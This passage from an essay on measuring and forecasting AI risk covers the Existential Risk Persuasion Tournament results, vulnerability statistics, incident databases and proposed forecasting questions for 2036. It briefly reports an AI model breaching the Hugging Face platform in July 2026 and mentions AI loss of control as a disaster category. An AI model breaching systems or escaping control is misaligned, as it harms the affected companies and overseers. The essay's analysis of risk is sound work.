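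However, the events came before the ratings. Respondents had just lived through a financial crisis and a decade of terrorist attacks, so the match may reflect only their memory of recent events. A real test would compare the same ratings with the events of 2013 to 2022.

The study also had to treat every risk as either present or absent in a given month. That works for a pandemic but not for "severe income disparity", which was present 90% of the time in the researchers' simulations and has no obvious starting date. Most AI harms would be hard to classify for the same reason.

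### Forecasts that waited 25 years

Few people have made precise long-range forecasts and kept them until they could be checked. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports such forecasts from 1988 and 1997. Participants estimated the chance that certain countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, with at least one verifiable test explosion as proof. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that certain borders would change.

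The researchers scored each answer with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result:

Brier score = (*f* − *x*)²,

where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

On nuclear weapons, specialists did better than other participants, averaging 0.034 against 0.057. Over ten and 25 years, they also clearly beat both a forecast of no change and a forecast that gave every country the same probability, equal to the share that actually changed. On borders, expertise made no significant difference, with specialists averaging 0.097 and the others 0.092. Accuracy fell with time on both subjects, but 2.5 times as fast for borders.

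So ten-year forecasts aren't hopeless, and expertise sometimes helps, but it would be a stretch to apply this to AI. The study had only 13 participants in 1988, four of them specialists, and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, so that forecasters had a reasonable chance of being right. A country needs years to build a nuclear weapon, and outsiders can often see it trying, whereas AI can do things today that few people expected three years ago.

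### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A newer project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, asked about AI directly. In it, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) answered questions about dangers to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. The median AI specialist put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2%.

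Nobody can say yet who is closer, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely each group had thought the AI results that actually occurred:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
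| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The other results don't support concluding from this that the specialists are also more likely to be right about catastrophe. Specialists in climate technology expected too much progress in their own field. They forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid change in whatever they study, which happened to be correct for AI.

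Across all the resolved questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

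This is somewhat encouraging for the Forum, because averaging a thousand answers should cancel out many individual mistakes, but it won't remove a mistake that most people share. If almost everyone underestimates how fast AI will improve, as happened in the tournament, the average will be too low.

Forecasters who underestimate AI progress do not necessarily underestimate its harm, because better AI could do more damage but could also find security flaws before criminals do. In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The answers to such questions could at least show, long before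 2100, whether the two groups are moving closer together.

### The two-year judgement so far

The Forum's respondents ranked AI 30th for the period to 2028. Fifteen months after they answered, one of the few large sets of figures outside jobs, weapons and information comes from software security. More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit, were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

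The stable share sounds reassuring, but 1.4% of a much larger number is still a much larger number:

100,000 × 0.014 = 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026,

compared with fewer than 700 in 2025, if the same share applied to a total below 50,000. The number of flaws that attackers used may therefore have doubled.

Twice as many reported vulnerabilities still wouldn't mean twice as much harm, because flaws range from ones that can let criminals into thousands of hospitals to ones in programs that hardly anyone uses. The total also depends on how hard people look for flaws. AI tools find many old ones, and if programmers fix them before attackers notice, software could be safer after a record year for vulnerabilities. Measuring severity would require knowing the victims' losses, which many companies prefer to keep quiet.

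Even perfect figures on losses would be weak evidence for or against the 30th-place ranking. Respondents could count such attacks under cyber insecurity, which they ranked 6th. The Forum's threshold for a global risk is also very high. Even if a "significant" share of world GDP means just 1%, that is more than $1 trillion. An AI model's breach of the Hugging Face platform in July 2026 was alarming, but it was one company's security failure and fell far below that threshold.

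The security figures are therefore consistent with a low two-year score, but we can't tell from them whether AI belongs in 30th place or 20th. The two-year period has more than a year left, and AI's rank also depends on what happens with the other 32 risks.

### Why not count AI incidents?

Two public collections of AI incidents might serve as a measure of harm. Editors of the AI Incident Database review reports submitted by the public, most of which come from news coverage. The OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches news articles automatically and also includes hazards, or events that could have led to harm.

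Thompson, in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, presents data from the AI Incident Database as showing rapid growth, but warns that most incidents of harm from AI go unreported. The number of entries depends on much more than the amount of harm:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share reported × share that meets the database's rules.

Suppose 10,000 incidents happen every year and half of those reported qualify for the database. If journalists and companies report 3% of incidents one year and 6% the next, the number of new entries rises from 150 to 300, although nothing has become more dangerous. Reporting probably rises when AI is in the news, so the incident count may share the survey's weakness of tracking news coverage.

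Press coverage also affects which incidents are recorded. A fake video of a film star will make the news in dozens of countries, whereas a faulty hospital system that delays treatment for forty patients may never become public. If it does, the editors must decide whether to count it as one incident or forty. Different rules on such cases, or on near misses, can produce very different totals from the same events. Some harm, such as the loss of jobs that companies would otherwise have advertised, never becomes an incident.

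If only large incidents were counted, such as those causing at least 100 deaths or $100 million in losses, a change in the count would be more likely to reflect a real change in how often they happen. An event that kills a hundred people is much harder to overlook than a biased chatbot reply, so the share reported should be higher and steadier. However, the count would miss most everyday harm.

### Three questions for 2036

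Tetlock and colleagues describe a "clairvoyance test" for forecasting questions. A clairvoyant who could see the future should be able to answer without asking what the question means. "How severe will adverse outcomes of AI technologies be?" fails badly. These three questions come much closer to passing:

1. **Jobs.** In the countries that belonged to the OECD in 2026, will the employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 be at least five percentage points lower in 2035 than in 2025, while output per hour worked is at least 20% higher after inflation?
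2. **Disasters.** Between 2027 and 2035, will any single event kill at least 10,000 people or cause at least $100 billion in direct losses within twelve months, and will an official inquiry conclude that it would not have happened without an AI system?
3. **Elections.** Between 2027 and 2035, will courts or electoral authorities in at least three countries annul a national election and give AI-generated content or AI-run accounts as a reason?

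All three would resolve on 31 December 2036, which leaves a year for statistics and inquiries to appear.

The first question is whether employment falls while productivity rises, so nobody has to prove that AI took a particular job. A 20% rise in productivity over ten years is about 1.8% a year. An ordinary recession would lower employment but probably wouldn't come with such steady growth in productivity. The age limits exclude most students and pensioners, so an ageing population wouldn't affect the answer much.

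The second question covers misuse, accidents and loss of control, because a disaster counts regardless of why the AI system contributed to it. It relies on an inquiry to establish the cause, which is a weakness for military AI. Thompson quotes a specialist who estimated that AI-enhanced drones had already caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war in Ukraine. That range spans a factor of a hundred, so investigators may not agree about a single attack. A government may also refuse to hold an inquiry.

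The disaster question should therefore have a fallback in case no inquiry reports in time. The Forum could name three judges in advance and accept their majority decision. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a similar method for artificial general intelligence, a term with many competing definitions. It asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that such a system existed by 2030. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has reviewed old long-range forecasts, also warns that agencies may stop measuring something reliably before a forecast falls due, so the jobs question should name a second source of employment figures.

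The elections question is the narrowest. It would miss a slow loss of trust, and some countries' courts might blame AI for a result their government disliked. Its advantage is that the court states in its ruling whether AI was a reason.

Respondents would give a probability for each question instead of a severity score. Suppose one answers 20%, 10% and 30%, and by the deadline only the elections question has come true. The average Brier score is

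(0.2² + 0.1² + 0.7²) / 3 = 0.18,

which is better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to separate skill from luck, so the Forum should ask about the same events by the end of 2028 and 2031 as well. It would get some answers early, and it could see whether respondents really expect most of the harm to come late, as the gap between 30th and 5th place implies.

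To check AI's rank as well as the worry behind it, the Forum would also need to ask about the other risks, using the same thresholds for deaths and losses. Three questions on each of the 33 risks would make 99, too many for a survey that people fill in quickly. The Forum could start with nine questions, covering AI and the two risks ranked next to it on the ten-year list, misinformation and natural resource shortages.
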